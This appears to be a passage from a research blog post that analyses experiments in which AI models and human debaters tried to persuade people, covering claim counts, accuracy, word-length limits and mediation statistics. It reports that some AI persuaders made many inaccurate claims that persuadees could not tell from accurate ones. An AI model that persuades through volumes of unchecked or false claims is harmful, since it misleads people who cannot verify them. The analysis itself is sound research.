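Nobody appears to have counted the figures, names, dates and sources each side used in a persuasion contest between AI and humans. This is a serious omission, because the number of claims doesn't measure how specific they are. A count of claims understates how much more information the AI supplies if its claims are also more specific, and overstates it if the human debaters chose a few precise, telling facts while the AI listed general ones.

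There are reasons to expect the AI's claims to be more specific. Its instructions asked for data points and named studies, and it doesn't have to look up or remember figures under time pressure as a person does. Specific claims also take more words, and the AI had room for them. That could be one reason it wrote more than six times as much as the coached debaters but made only slightly more claims per 100 words.

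The closest evidence on human and AI writing suggests instead that people argue more specifically. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared essays by people and by five language models on the same debate questions. The human essays came from the *New York Times* and *Boston Review*, which had invited several writers to answer each question. In the researchers' qualitative reading, the models often supported their positions with general, hedged points, while the people preferred concrete points specific to the topic.

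That finding doesn't transfer easily to the UK contests. The essay prompts didn't tell the models to lead with evidence and cite studies. The human writers were invited contributors who could revise their work and check numbers before publishing, whereas the debaters had about a minute and a half per message. The essays show that people can be more concrete than AI when they have time. So if the debaters were vague in the chats, the format may explain it better than any general human tendency to be vague.

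Anyone with access to the conversations could measure the claims' specificity fairly easily, because the counting software has already listed the claims. A second pass could count how many contain a number or name a source. Outsiders can't do this on a useful scale because Hackenburg and colleagues have published only 24 example conversations. A policy of the UK AI Security Institute, which funded the work, prevents them from sharing the rest. The transcripts often contain personal data, and someone could use transcripts labelled with their persuasive effects to train a more persuasive model.

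### Many claims, but similar ones

Although an AI may make 37 claims in one conversation, AI models seem to draw on a narrower range of arguments than people do across many pieces of writing. Kim and colleagues collected 1,039 human essays from 195 *New York Times* debates and had the five models answer the same questions. They used a Gemini model to extract each essay's main argument and to judge whether any two arguments in the same debate substantially overlapped. They counted an argument as unique if it had no such overlap.

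Arguments are more likely to overlap in larger groups, so the researchers calculated how often an argument would be unique in a sample of at most five people. Suppose nine people wrote about a question and two of them made the same argument. If a random sample of five includes one of the two, the other has a 50% chance of being left out, so the argument counts as half unique.

On this measure, 65.3% of the human main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. The models came from competing companies but often took the same positions. When asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five argued for keeping the hygiene that prevents disease and giving up the anxious pursuit of total sterility. Two of the nine human writers said something similar. Others wrote about advertising that plays on social fears, ideas of cleanliness that differ between cultures, and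 the religious meaning of purification.

The pattern also held for supporting points, which are closer to factual claims than main arguments are. In essays that made the same main argument, 41.0% of the human supporting points were unique, compared with 9.1% of the models'. In the longer *Boston Review* essays, 78.6% of the human main arguments were unique, compared with 18.4% of the models'.

When the researchers told the models to make their essays as different from one another as possible, the share of unique main arguments rose to between 45% and 82%, depending on the model. But a typical model produced only about half of the distinct arguments that the human writers had made, and the models tended to miss the narrower and more personal ones. Much of the new variety came from arguments that none of the human writers had raised.

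Repeating the same points to different people makes little difference within a single conversation, because a persuadee who hears ten good points about the monarchy is unlikely to care that someone else heard the same ten. It could matter more to a person who has many such conversations, since a second AI persuader would have less to add than a second human. The UK contests mostly avoided this problem because each persuadee discussed an issue only once within an experiment.

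Repetition within a conversation could inflate the count. The software goes through each message separately, so a statistic that the AI gives in its second message and repeats in its fifth may count twice. In the quiz contest, Liu and colleagues measured how many of the words in a persuader's latest message had already appeared in an earlier message to the same person. The share was almost the same for humans (43.4%) and Claude (44.5%). They also had a newer Claude model count repeated sentence patterns and rhetorical habits, and it found an average of 3.1 for each human persuader and 5.3 for Claude. AI persuaders may therefore repeat their style more than people do without repeating many more of their words. But neither measure counts repeated facts, and persuaders had little reason to repeat facts in the quiz because each question was about something new.

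### How many of the claims are true?

In the UK contests, Hackenburg and colleagues found that some of the AI models were more accurate on average than the human groups, while others were far less accurate.

These averages may also compare claims that aren't equally easy to get right. "Crashes fell" is true if crashes fell by any amount, while "yearly injuries had fallen from 61 to 44" can be wrong about the start, the end or the period. If one side makes more specific claims, a fact-checker has more details to find wrong. Nobody has measured specificity, so it isn't clear which side this favors.

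Persuadees could barely tell accurate persuaders from inaccurate ones, so a persuader in these conversations faces almost no penalty for being wrong. The correlation between how accurate the claims were and how accurate persuadees thought they were was only 0.05, where 0 means no relationship. Few people know last year's asylum figures by heart, and they can't look up every number when a new one comes every 50 words or so.

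Pushing a model to supply more facts can make it less accurate. In the *Levers* study, 62% of GPT-4o's claims were accurate when it followed the information prompt, compared with 78% under the other prompts. David Rand, a co-author of the study, explained the drop in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* by saying that a persuader needing enough facts will eventually run out of good ones and have to use worse ones. On this account, the model produces falsehoods because the instruction calls for more facts than it has, not because falsehoods persuade better.

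Accuracy rates alone can also mislead because the AI makes so many more claims. If an AI made 37 claims in a conversation and 62% were accurate, it would give the persuadee about 14 inaccurate claims and 23 accurate ones, five times as many as a coached debater makes in total. Even if all 4.6 of the coached debater's claims were false, the AI would need to be accurate about 88% of the time to make fewer false claims.

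## What happens when the AI must write as briefly and slowly as a person?

In their second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tested two ways to shrink the AI's lead over the debaters. They coached the debaters on the AI that had beaten them, and they made some of the AI persuaders write about as briefly and slowly as a debater. Coaching closed only part of the gap, while the limits closed all of it.

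### Coaching the debaters

There was some reason to expect coaching to work, since people have become better at board games after exposure to AI programs that beat the best human players. Of the 56 debaters in the first contest, 43 returned and spent two four-hour sessions with the coaching tool. They read the AI's instructions and its suggested replies, and could also chat with it and see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the persuadee.

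Until they saw these scores, the debaters had received no feedback on how persuasive they were, so someone whose personal stories never persuaded anyone had no way of finding out. Afterwards they argued about the same ten issues for the same kinds of rewards. The top four won cash prizes, and every debater earned a bonus for each conversation, based on their persuasive effect relative to the AI's. These bonuses came to about £267 per person.

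After coaching, the debaters' messages were about ten words longer, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the gain was not statistically significant. Their effect of 9.7 points was still the largest of any human group. The AI's lead over them was 4.1 points, down from 6.0 before coaching. (The 6.0 is larger than the 4.6 given earlier because it compares the debaters only with the AI in the same experiment, while the 4.6 comes from an analysis that pools three experiments.)

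Coaching may still help, since the interval allows for a gain of 2.5 points, about two-fifths of the original gap. Eight hours is also a short course for people who had been debating for almost nine years on average, and a longer one might do more. But every returning debater was coached, so even the one-point gain could have come from practice in the first contest, where each held about 20 conversations.

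Coaching also didn't make the debaters faster. They averaged about 34 words a minute before it and 32 afterwards, including time spent reading and thinking, so people had to wait longer for their longer messages. A debater who has seen the AI's 294-word answer may know exactly what to say next, but still has to type it.

### Slowing and shortening the AI

The Constrained AI condition tested throughput, the amount of text a persuader produces in a given time. Hackenburg and colleagues set targets of 51 words per message and 92 seconds per reply, based on the debaters' behavior in the first contest.

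The delay was easy to arrange. For each message, software drew a waiting time at random from a bell-shaped distribution with the extremes cut off. Length was harder, because the models followed word limits only loosely. Some kept writing too much and others too little. The researchers therefore gave up on matching each message and matched the average instead, by giving each model a new word target every day:

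**target = (E − pM) / (1 − p)**

Here E is the debaters' average message length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the planned sample that the researchers have collected. The target is the average length the model's remaining messages must have for its final average to equal E.

If the debaters average 51 words and a model has averaged 60 with half the sample collected, the formula gives (51 − 0.5 × 60) / (1 − 0.5) = 42. Half the messages at 60 words and half at 42 average to 51 words.

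The rule works only if the model's replies match the new target. If this model wrote 50 words when asked for 42, it would finish with an average of 55. Corrections can also become large near the end of data collection. A model that had averaged 53 words with 90% of the sample collected would get a target of 33, although its average was only two words too high. Two people talking to the same model on different days might therefore have received replies of quite different lengths.

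In practice Constrained AI averaged 55 words, slightly over its target but very close to what the debaters had written before coaching.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per reply | Points behind the unconstrained AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters before coaching | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| Constrained AI | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unconstrained AI | 294 | less than 1 | – |

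Under these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with a difference of 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6). The unconstrained AI beat Constrained AI by 4.2 points (interval 2.8 to 5.5). This second comparison is better evidence about causes because persuadees were randomly assigned to the two versions, so something about the limits must have made the AI less persuasive.

Conversations with the two versions lasted about the same number of turns, even though persuadees could leave after their second turn, so fewer exchanges can't be the reason.

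The AI also kept most of its persuasive effect. The unconstrained AI moved people by about 14 points in the first two experiments, so a loss of 4.2 points left Constrained AI with about 70% of that effect. Its messages were 81% shorter, but it moved people by almost ten points, about twice as much as random laypeople did. If a regulator or chat platform forced AI persuaders to be this brief and slow, they would still be about as persuasive as elite debaters with eight hours of coaching.

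### How persuadees rated the shorter, slower AI

After each conversation, the people being persuaded rated their partner on seven items. Hackenburg and colleagues reasoned that if the AI persuades by supplying information, the limits on length and speed should lower its ratings for information more than for warmth.

| Rating | Change under the limits (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Strength of the partner's arguments | about −11.8 |
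| How much the persuadee learned | about −11.8 |
| Feeling understood | −6.8 |
| Enjoyment | −6.4 |
| How human the partner seemed | +7.5 |

The two informational ratings fell almost twice as far as the ratings for understanding and enjoyment, and the rating for human-likeness rose. This pattern fits the prediction. It also counts against the simpler explanation that people who were persuaded less rated everything about the conversation lower, which would have reduced all the ratings by similar amounts.

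But the ratings would probably look like this even if information had nothing to do with persuasion. A 55-word message has less room for information than a 294-word message, so persuadees should report learning less from it, whatever changed their minds. The ratings are good evidence that the limits removed information, but much weaker evidence that this is why the AI lost its lead.

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the constraint acts primarily on information "rather than on warmth, rapport, or perceived humanness". That seems a little too strong, because feeling understood fell by 6.8 points, more than half the fall in learning. The shorter messages could explain this, since an AI with 294 words can restate the persuadee's worry and answer each part of it before making its own case, while an AI with 55 words has to choose which of these to do. If feeling understood makes people more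 willing to change their minds, its fall could account for some of the lost persuasion.

Another weakness of the learning item is that it measures how much persuadees felt they had learned. Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims were as strongly associated with a sense of having learned a lot as accurate claims were. A high rating therefore means that the conversation seemed informative, but some of what the persuadee "learned" may have been false.

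The rise in human-likeness is easier to interpret, because most people expect someone typing to send short messages after a pause. The constrained AI seemed more human but persuaded less, so any benefit of seeming human was too small to make up for whatever the AI lost.

### What else changed along with the facts

The constrained AI wrote less and replied more slowly than the unconstrained AI, and the experiment did not test either limit alone. The unconstrained AI sent about 1,900 words per conversation, which take roughly eight minutes to read at an ordinary speed of 240 words a minute, and the person spent almost no time waiting. The constrained AI sent about 350 words, which take roughly a minute and a half to read, and its delays added up to about ten minutes.

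Waiting could affect persuasion independently of the facts in a reply. During a 92-second wait, a persuadee can think of objections, lose interest or open another tab. But a pause could also make the reply more persuasive by making it seem more considered. The experiment can't show which of these happened, or how much either mattered.

Constrained AI had less room for facts, but also for explanations, examples, concessions and answers to side points, any of which could persuade. An explanation of why lower speed limits reduce injuries contains few checkable facts, yet for some readers it may be the most convincing part of the message.

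Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the rate at which the AI produces text "is likely to be the source of its persuasive edge". The experiment supports this well, but their further suggestion, that the rate matters because it lets the AI make more factual claims, needs other evidence.

Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (2026) quotes Tom Stafford, a psychologist at the University of Sheffield, who argues that the AI's method "isn't some sinister magic", because it persuades more when it produces more facts. He sees this as good news about human reasonableness, since persuaders who need evidence can't stray too far from reality. He may be right that facts explain the AI's advantage, but the experiment that limited the AI's length and speed can't show this alone, because it would have had the same result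 if long, prompt replies persuaded people for some other reason. The people being persuaded could also barely tell accurate persuaders from inaccurate ones, so a persuader may only need claims that sound like evidence.

Techdirt also expects AI to become more persuasive because its knowledge and speed are still improving. Better-chosen facts might still help, but faster replies would add little, because the AI already responds in under a second and a reply of nearly 300 words takes over a minute to read.

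### Does the tie mean that they are equally skilled?

*Believe Me*, a newsletter essay about AI and journalism, says the result hints that language models may be better at "volume of argument" than at argument itself, though its author suspects that they have other advantages too. The tie is consistent with that interpretation. But even without most of that volume, Constrained AI did as well as people who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international debating competition, so it can hardly be bad at argument.

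*gradual disempowerment from ai in competitive debating*, a blog post about the same experiments, says that in 2019 a specialized AI could gather and organize information but could not persuade as well as an elite debater. If that is right, today's models must have gained something besides a supply of facts, such as the ability to fit them to what the other person has just said.

The AI and the debaters may differ in skill despite the tie. The interval is consistent with either side being ahead by about a point and a half. The result is also an average over several models, so the best of them might beat the debaters under the same limits while a weaker one loses.

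Hackenburg and colleagues matched the AI to the debaters on individual messages but not on whole conversations. Constrained AI sent more messages, so it wrote more in total and made more than twice as many factual claims. The debaters had the same effect with less text and far fewer factual claims, which suggests that they were doing something else well.

Other features of the contest favored the debaters. They had chosen the issues, researched them and studied their opponent, and they wrote at their natural pace. The AI was still following its instructions to argue from information, which may be a poor plan in only 51 words. A prompt written for short messages might have told the AI to pick one striking fact and ask a good question about it. As far as the published methods show, the researchers changed the AI's length and speed without looking for the best way to argue under those limits.

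So either side could have an advantage despite the tie. The tie also doesn't show who would win if both had the AI's throughput, since the debaters have never had the chance to write 294 words at a time.

Whether the limits make the contest fairer depends on the purpose of the comparison. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, calls them "artificial constraints", without which people don't match the AI. (Clark co-founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models in these contests.) *gradual disempowerment from ai in competitive debating* says that the tie gives "a more mixed picture", depending on what counts as a fair comparison. Clark's description is apt if the aim is to learn what happens when a campaign uses a chatbot, because no campaign would choose to make its chatbot wait 92 seconds and then send 51 words. But the limits are useful for finding out why the AI wins, because removing an advantage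 shows how much it contributed.

### Experiments that could separate the parts

The simplest next step would be to vary length and delay independently. Hackenburg and colleagues have results for two of the four possible combinations.

| | Reply at once | Reply after about 92 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| About 294 words | Unconstrained AI | No data |
| About 55 words | No data | Constrained AI, 4.2 points less persuasive |

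An AI that sent short messages without a delay would be especially informative. If it did as badly as Constrained AI, length would explain the loss. If it did as well as the unconstrained AI, the delay would explain it. A result in between would mean both matter. The other missing version, long messages after a delay, would show whether the two effects add up or whether delay matters less when messages are long.

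This would be cheap compared with the existing experiments because it needs no debaters or canvassers. The researchers ran 1,396 conversations with Constrained AI and estimated its loss to within about 1.4 points. Groups of a similar size should be enough to distinguish a four-point loss from no loss, but measuring precisely how much of the loss comes from length and how much from delay would take more conversations.

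Separating the effect of facts from that of length is harder. Researchers could test a version of the AI that writes 294 words per message but makes only about two factual claims in each, the same number as Constrained AI. If it persuaded as well as the unconstrained AI, the extra claims could not explain the AI's lead. If it did much worse, that would suggest that facts matter, but only if the researchers had replaced the missing claims with good material, because 250 words of padding would bore people whether or not they wanted facts. A convincing test would need several kinds of replacement, such as moral arguments, personal stories and careful explanations, each as well written as the factual version. It could also include a short message with as many claims as would fit.

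Researchers could also let the humans send more text faster, instead of restricting the AI. Debaters could write paragraphs of evidence in advance, and the researchers could load them into a menu inside the chat. Supervising the writing would keep out AI-generated text, as the ban on pasting was meant to do. If the AI's lead vanished, that would be strong evidence that slow typing had held the humans back. If most of the lead remained, the AI would probably be better at choosing facts or at fitting them to the person.

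Dictation would let debaters send long answers that they hadn't prepared. People speak at roughly 150 words a minute, more than four times the debaters' pace in the chats, so a debater could answer an objection about the cost of the monarchy in 200 words within a minute and a half. Software could turn the speech into text, and the persuadee would see only the text, so voice and accent would play no part.

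## Do claim counts account statistically for the AI's lead?

The experiment with Constrained AI couldn't isolate the effect of facts. Hackenburg and colleagues also tested statistically whether persuaders who made more factual claims had larger persuasive effects, and then whether the AI still led after they adjusted for the number of claims in each conversation.

### The pattern across 13 groups

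The first analysis has 13 data points, each showing the average number of claims per conversation and the persuasive effect for one human group or one version of the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues fitted a straight line to these points, with claims on a logarithmic scale. Claim counts predicted 89% of the variation in persuasive effects (R² = 0.89).

On a logarithmic scale, going from 3 claims to 6 is as big a step as going from 20 to 40, so each extra claim matters less than the one before. A straight-line relationship between claims and persuasion could hardly fit both the human and AI results. The AI beat the coached debaters by 4.1 points with about 32 more claims, or 0.13 points per claim. The uncoached debaters made only about three claims, so at that rate random laypeople would have trailed them by only about 0.4 points even if the laypeople had made none. The laypeople actually trailed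 by about 3.6 points.

An R² of 0.89 across all 13 points isn't surprising by itself. The AI makes many claims and persuades well, while humans make few and persuade less, so the points fall into two clusters. A line through two clusters fits well whatever the reason they differ, and writing speed would probably predict persuasion well too. The fit within each cluster is more informative, because a general difference between people and machines can't explain it. R² was 0.89 among the human groups and 0.90 among the AI versions.

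Still, the first two experiments had only four human groups: random laypeople, tournament winners, and the debaters before and after coaching. If claim counts and persuasion were unrelated, four points would produce an R² of 0.89 or more about 6% of the time. The groups also differ in skill, and a champion debater probably knows more facts and argues better with them. The constrained AI versions made fewer claims and persuaded less, but much of that fit could come from the limits on length and speed, which affected more than the number of claims.

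Correlations between group averages also tend to be much stronger than correlations between individuals. Suppose that claims make the groups' average attitudes differ by about 3 points, while individual attitudes vary by about 20 points for other reasons. Claims would explain only about 2% of the variation between individuals. But averaging over 1,000 conversations per group cancels out most of the individual variation, so claims would explain about 96% of the variation between the group averages. Claims could therefore be a poor predictor of whether a particular conversation changes someone's mind, even with an R² of 0.89 between groups.

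### Adjusting for claims in each conversation

The second analysis uses individual conversations instead of group averages. In the notation of the earlier model, it looks like this:

`post ~ pre + issue + attempt + log(claims) + human + (1 | persuader) + (1 | persuadee)`

Two new terms replace "group". The first, "log(claims)", is the logarithm of the number of factual claims the persuader made. The second, "human", is 1 if the persuader was a person and 0 if it was an AI.

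The coefficient on "human" estimates how much better or worse people persuade than the AI in conversations with the same number of claims. It should be about zero if claims explain the AI's whole lead, and close to the full human deficit, which ranged from about 4 to 8 points depending on the group, if they explain none of it.

| Conversations included | Coefficient on "human" (points) | 95% confidence interval |
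|---|---|---|
| Without Constrained AI | −0.9 | −3.0 to 1.1 |
| With Constrained AI | +1.4 | −0.1 to 3.0 |

Hackenburg and colleagues call this number the AI-vs-human coefficient but label it "β_human", which implies that a positive value favors humans. The change between the two rows confirms this. Constrained AI made more claims than the coached debaters without persuading any better, so including it should make AI look worse for a given number of claims. The coefficient rose when they included constrained AI, so higher values must favor the humans.

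At equal numbers of claims, the AI led by 0.9 points in the first analysis and trailed by 1.4 in the second. Neither difference is statistically distinguishable from zero, and adding the canvassers' conversations from the third experiment didn't change that. Hackenburg and colleagues consider this consistent with claims accounting for much of the AI's lead.

That is a fair description, but "not distinguishable from zero" includes a wide range of values here. The first interval allows for an AI lead of 3.0 points unrelated to the number of claims, which would be half of the AI's six-point lead over the uncoached debaters.

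The first estimate also depends on the assumption that persuasion rises with the logarithm of the number of claims. The unconstrained AI averaged 37 claims and the best human group 4.6, so their claim counts probably overlapped in few conversations, and the comparison between them relies on the assumed curve. Constrained AI, at about 12 claims, falls between them, and including it moved the estimate by 2.3 points.

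### Why equal claims may not mean a fair comparison

A more basic problem is that persuadees were randomly assigned to a human or an AI, but not to a number of claims, which depended partly on how the conversation went. A curious, talkative person may stay for ten turns and ask for evidence, while a bored one leaves after two. The curious person hears more claims and may also be easier to persuade, even if the claims themselves make no difference.

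Random assignment doesn't solve this, even though it makes curious people equally common in both groups. Simonsohn (2022), in *Mediation Analysis is Counterintuitively Invalid*, explains why with the example of a calculus course. Some students are randomly assigned weekly quizzes, which make them study more. Students who love math also study more, and they do better in the exam for other reasons too.

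If two students studied for the same number of hours but only one had quizzes, the one without quizzes probably loves math more, because she studied just as much with less pressure. She is therefore likely to get the better grade. Among students with equal study hours, quizzes will look useless or even harmful, although they helped everyone who had them. An analyst who adjusts for study hours will attribute too much of the quizzes' benefit to those hours.

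The same thing could happen with persuasion. A human who makes 12 claims in a conversation has made far more than usual, perhaps because the persuadee was unusually interested. An unconstrained AI that makes only 12 has made far fewer than usual, perhaps because the persuadee wanted to leave. Comparing such conversations would match the humans' most receptive listeners with the AI's least receptive ones, which would shrink the AI's lead even if factual claims persuaded nobody.

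This bias can be large. In Simonsohn's simulated data, a variable that played no part in an effect appeared to explain all of it.

Claims could also look less useful than they are, because a stubborn persuadee who raises one objection after another may draw out more facts while changing their mind less. The model adjusts for each person's starting attitude, which accounts for some differences in stubbornness but not for curiosity, mood or anything else that the starting attitude doesn't reflect.

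More data of the same kind wouldn't settle the matter. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto prove in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* (2010) that the data contain no information about whether the key assumption holds, namely that the mediator is as good as random after the statistical adjustments. They therefore propose calculating how strong an unmeasured influence would have to be to change the result. The result is more credible if only an implausibly strong influence could change it.

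Such a calculation would be useful here, but it covers only influences that exist before the treatment, such as a persuadee's curiosity, and not things that the treatment itself changes. An AI persuader also writes longer messages, replies faster and may sound more confident. Any of these could go along with more claims and also persuade people, so an analysis that includes claims but leaves out these other differences can attribute their effects to claims.

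Bullock, Green and Ha raise similar objections in *Yes, but what's the mechanism?* (2010). They conclude that inferences about mediators are far harder than psychologists usually assume, and point out that even experiments don't remove some of the threats to these inferences. The regression is therefore better evidence that claims could explain the AI's lead than that they do.

### Checking the claims explanation against Constrained AI

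If the number of claims drives persuasion, a curve based on some persuaders should predict how persuasive the others are. The following check uses only rounded averages from the second experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, who don't report this check themselves.

The coached debaters made about 4.6 claims per conversation and the unconstrained AI about 37, and the AI was 4.1 points more persuasive. If persuasion rises with the natural logarithm of claims, the slope between the two is:

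**4.1 / (ln 37 − ln 4.6) = 4.1 / 2.08 = 1.97 points per unit**

One unit on this scale means multiplying the number of claims by about 2.7. Doubling the claims would add about 1.4 points.

Constrained AI made about 12 claims, compared with 4.6 for the coached debaters and 37 for the unconstrained AI. Based on these counts, it should have beaten the debaters by 1.97 × (ln 12 − ln 4.6), or 1.9 points, and lost to the unconstrained AI by 1.97 × (ln 37 − ln 12), or 2.2 points. It actually tied with the debaters and lost to the unconstrained AI by 4.2 points.

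Both misses come from the same shortfall. The predictions place Constrained AI partway between the debaters and the unconstrained AI, but it was level with the debaters, about two points lower than predicted. If we combine the three published confidence intervals and treat the groups as independent, the 95% interval for this shortfall is roughly 0.6 to 3.2 points. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain it, if the claim counts are right.

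The limits may have hurt the AI in ways other than reducing its factual claims. On this slope, the lost claims explain only about half of the 4.2-point loss. The rest could come from the waiting, the missing explanations or the weaker sense of being understood. Alternatively, the debaters may have been better than the AI at something other than supplying facts, such as picking the fact that mattered to the person they were talking to.

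A third possibility is that the software undercounted the debaters' claims. If it missed half of them, the true figure would be about 9.2, and constrained AI should have led the debaters by only 0.8 points and trailed the unconstrained AI by 3.3. Both numbers fall within the published intervals, so an undercount on this scale would remove most of the conflict. A curve that flattens less sharply than the logarithm would also reduce it.

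The same slope predicts the effect of coaching better. Coaching raised the debaters' number of claims by 54%, so the predicted gain is 1.97 × ln 1.54, or 0.9 points, and the actual gain was 1.0. But this is weak support, because the actual gain was not statistically significant.

Comparisons between AI versions give a steeper slope. The limits cut the AI's claims from 37 to 12 and its effect by 4.2 points, which is 3.7 points per natural-log unit of claims. In the *Levers* study, where every persuader was an AI, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated an effect of 15.9 points for the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt, personalization and extra training, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. The AI made 22.1 claims per conversation in those combinations and 5.6 on average. The slope is therefore about 4.7 points per log unit, though the combinations differed in much more than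 claims.

If the slope of 3.7 also applied between humans and AI, the unconstrained AI should have beaten the coached debaters by almost eight points, not four. The debaters were more persuasive than would be expected of an AI version that made as few claims. This helps explain why the coefficient on "human" turned positive when the regression included Constrained AI.

### Claims or words?

Persuaders who make more claims usually write more, so word count could account for the AI's lead just as well. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, which favors an explanation based on factual claims over one based on length.

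The answer is different in the second experiment. The unconstrained AI wrote about 1,900 words per conversation, Constrained AI about 350 and the coached debaters about 290. The check above also works for word counts, again with a line on a logarithmic scale from the coached debaters to the unconstrained AI.

| Comparison | Actual difference (95% interval) | Predicted from claims | Predicted from words |
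|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained AI minus coached debaters | 0.0 (−1.7 to 1.6) | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Unconstrained AI minus Constrained AI | 4.2 (2.8 to 5.5) | 2.2 | 3.7 |

The predictions from words are much closer, because Constrained AI and the debaters wrote about the same amount.

This result counts against treating claims as the only part of a message that matters. It doesn't show that words persuade people regardless of content, because word count is a rough measure of everything in a message, including its facts, explanations, concessions and sympathy. Delay also complicates the comparison, because Constrained AI and the debaters were slow as well as brief.

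Claims and words rise and fall together, so choosing between them with 13 data points is also hard. By a standard calculation, an R² of 0.89 from 13 points has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.67 to 0.97. A few groups that happen to lie close to one measure's line could easily give it a modest advantage over the other.

### Does it matter whether the claims are true?

Hackenburg and colleagues also tried counting only the accurate claims. R² fell to 0.75, so the total number of claims, including the false ones, was the better predictor.

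The count of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the count of all claims (R² of 0.75 against 0.89). If only true information changed minds, the accurate count should have done at least as well. But the gap is fairly weak evidence, partly because there are so few data points. Counting accurate claims also requires software to judge each claim as well as find it, and mistakes in those judgements would lower R² even if accuracy mattered a great deal.

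The *Levers* study is more informative because it was much larger. Hackenburg and colleagues found no evidence that conversations with more inaccurate claims were more persuasive, after controlling for the total number of claims. When the total stays the same, one more inaccurate claim means one fewer accurate claim. The finding therefore suggests that false claims are no more persuasive than true ones, but they could still be just as persuasive.

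Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three reasons why the number of claims might matter. Each claim may add a little to the case, or making many claims may raise the chance that one of them persuades. People may also take a large number of claims as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing each one. All three could work with false claims as well as true ones, as long as the people being persuaded don't notice the difference.

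## Does adding or removing facts change how persuasive an AI is?

A regression on claim counts compares AIs with humans, and the two differ in much more than how many facts they supply. Several research teams have avoided this problem by studying only AI persuaders and varying how many facts they use. If claims cause the AI's lead over humans, an AI that makes more claims should persuade better, and one that makes hardly any should lose much of its effect. Results that contradicted this prediction would be strong evidence against the claims explanation, while results that matched it would show that facts help an AI persuade but leave open whether something else explains its lead over humans.

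### Asking for more facts

In the largest test, the *Levers* study, Hackenburg and colleagues had AI models discuss political issues with 76,977 UK adults. They randomly gave the models one of eight prompts. A basic prompt was only an instruction to be as persuasive as possible, and an information prompt emphasized facts and evidence. Others called for techniques such as storytelling or moral reframing (arguing from values the other person already holds).

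The information prompt worked best, moving people by 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for the basic prompt, which made it 27% more persuasive. The next-best prompt's advantage over the basic one was only about 60% as large. Moral reframing did worse than the basic prompt, as did deep canvassing, a technique that relies on sympathetic listening and personal experience. So giving the AI a detailed strategy was not enough on its own to make it more persuasive.

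Prompts that produced more claims also tended to produce more persuasion, with each extra claim associated with a gain of 0.30 points. The rate was lower in the contest with the coached debaters, where the AI's lead came to 0.13 points per extra claim.

Hackenburg and colleagues also compared all the versions of the AI they tested, which differed in model, training and prompt. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effects. Among models that companies such as OpenAI had already trained for conversation, it explained 75%. These percentages have the same weakness as the analysis of 13 groups, because a version that makes more claims may also be better at arguing.

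One training method made AI more persuasive while adding few factual claims. The researchers built a "reward model", a second AI that predicted how persuasive a reply would be, and used it to pick the best of at least 12 candidate replies. For the open models in the second experiment, this raised the persuasive effect by 2.3 points but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims would account for about 0.35 points, so most of the gain probably came from choosing replies that were more persuasive for other reasons.

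### Forbidding facts

A stricter test is to tell an AI to persuade without facts. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) ran this test before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. Each AI argued for one of the two leading candidates, chosen at random. In the no-facts condition, the researchers told the AI not to use facts, evidence or reason-based strategies. Voters rated their preference from 0 for one candidate to 100 for the other.

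The persuasive effect here is the gap between voters who heard the case for one candidate and those who heard the case for the other, so it combines movement in both directions. In Canada, each AI moved voters about five points towards its candidate when it used facts, and between two and two and a half points when it didn't.

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) ran a similar test on conspiracy theories. They asked 1,290 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and then had GPT-4 argue against it. One version had to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument, although it still said that the theory was false. They measured how far belief fell on a scale from 0 to 100.

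| Experiment | Effect with facts (points) | Effect without facts (points) | Share of effect lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian election | 10.0 | 4.2 | 59% |
| Polish election | 9.9 | 2.2 | 78% |
| Conspiracy theories | 10.9 | 3.8 | 65% |

All three losses are statistically significant, though their sizes are uncertain. In Canada, for example, the 95% confidence interval for the loss runs from 2.5 to 9.3 points. Not every change to the AI's instructions caused such a loss. When Lin and colleagues stopped the AI in Poland from personalizing its arguments, its persuasive effect fell by only 1.6 points, which could easily be chance.

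People in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). Such a warning might make people demand more evidence than usual. But *Just the Facts* also included a version that warned people in advance, and Costello and colleagues found no clear difference between its effect and that of the usual version.

A loss of this size would remove the AI's lead over people. If the AI in the UK contests lost between 59% and 78% of its 12.9-point effect, it would move persuadees by about three to five points, no more than random laypeople did. This is only a rough estimate, because the issues, models and outcome measures differed between the studies.

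The bans also cut the AI's factual claims further than a comparison with humans requires. In *Just the Facts*, the AI made 0.7 specific empirical claims per conversation under the ban and about 13 in the other conditions. The debaters in the UK contests made few claims, but they were free to use evidence. The bans are therefore better evidence that an AI needs some facts than that 37 claims persuade better than three.

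In another condition of *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues told the AI to keep its replies as short as it could while still being persuasive. It wrote about half as many words as in the usual condition and made 17.7 claims per conversation instead of 26.2. Belief fell by 13.8 points, slightly more than in the usual condition, although the difference could be due to chance.

Costello and colleagues suggest that the right counterevidence may matter more than the number of facts. They may be right, but this result is only weak evidence against the importance of claim volume. Based on the logarithmic slopes calculated from the UK contests, cutting claims from 26.2 to 17.7 would reduce persuasion by only about 0.8 to 1.5 points, while the experiment had a good chance of detecting only differences of at least six or seven points. Cutting claims from 26 to three would be a much better test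 of whether volume explains the AI's lead.

### The same facts without a conversation

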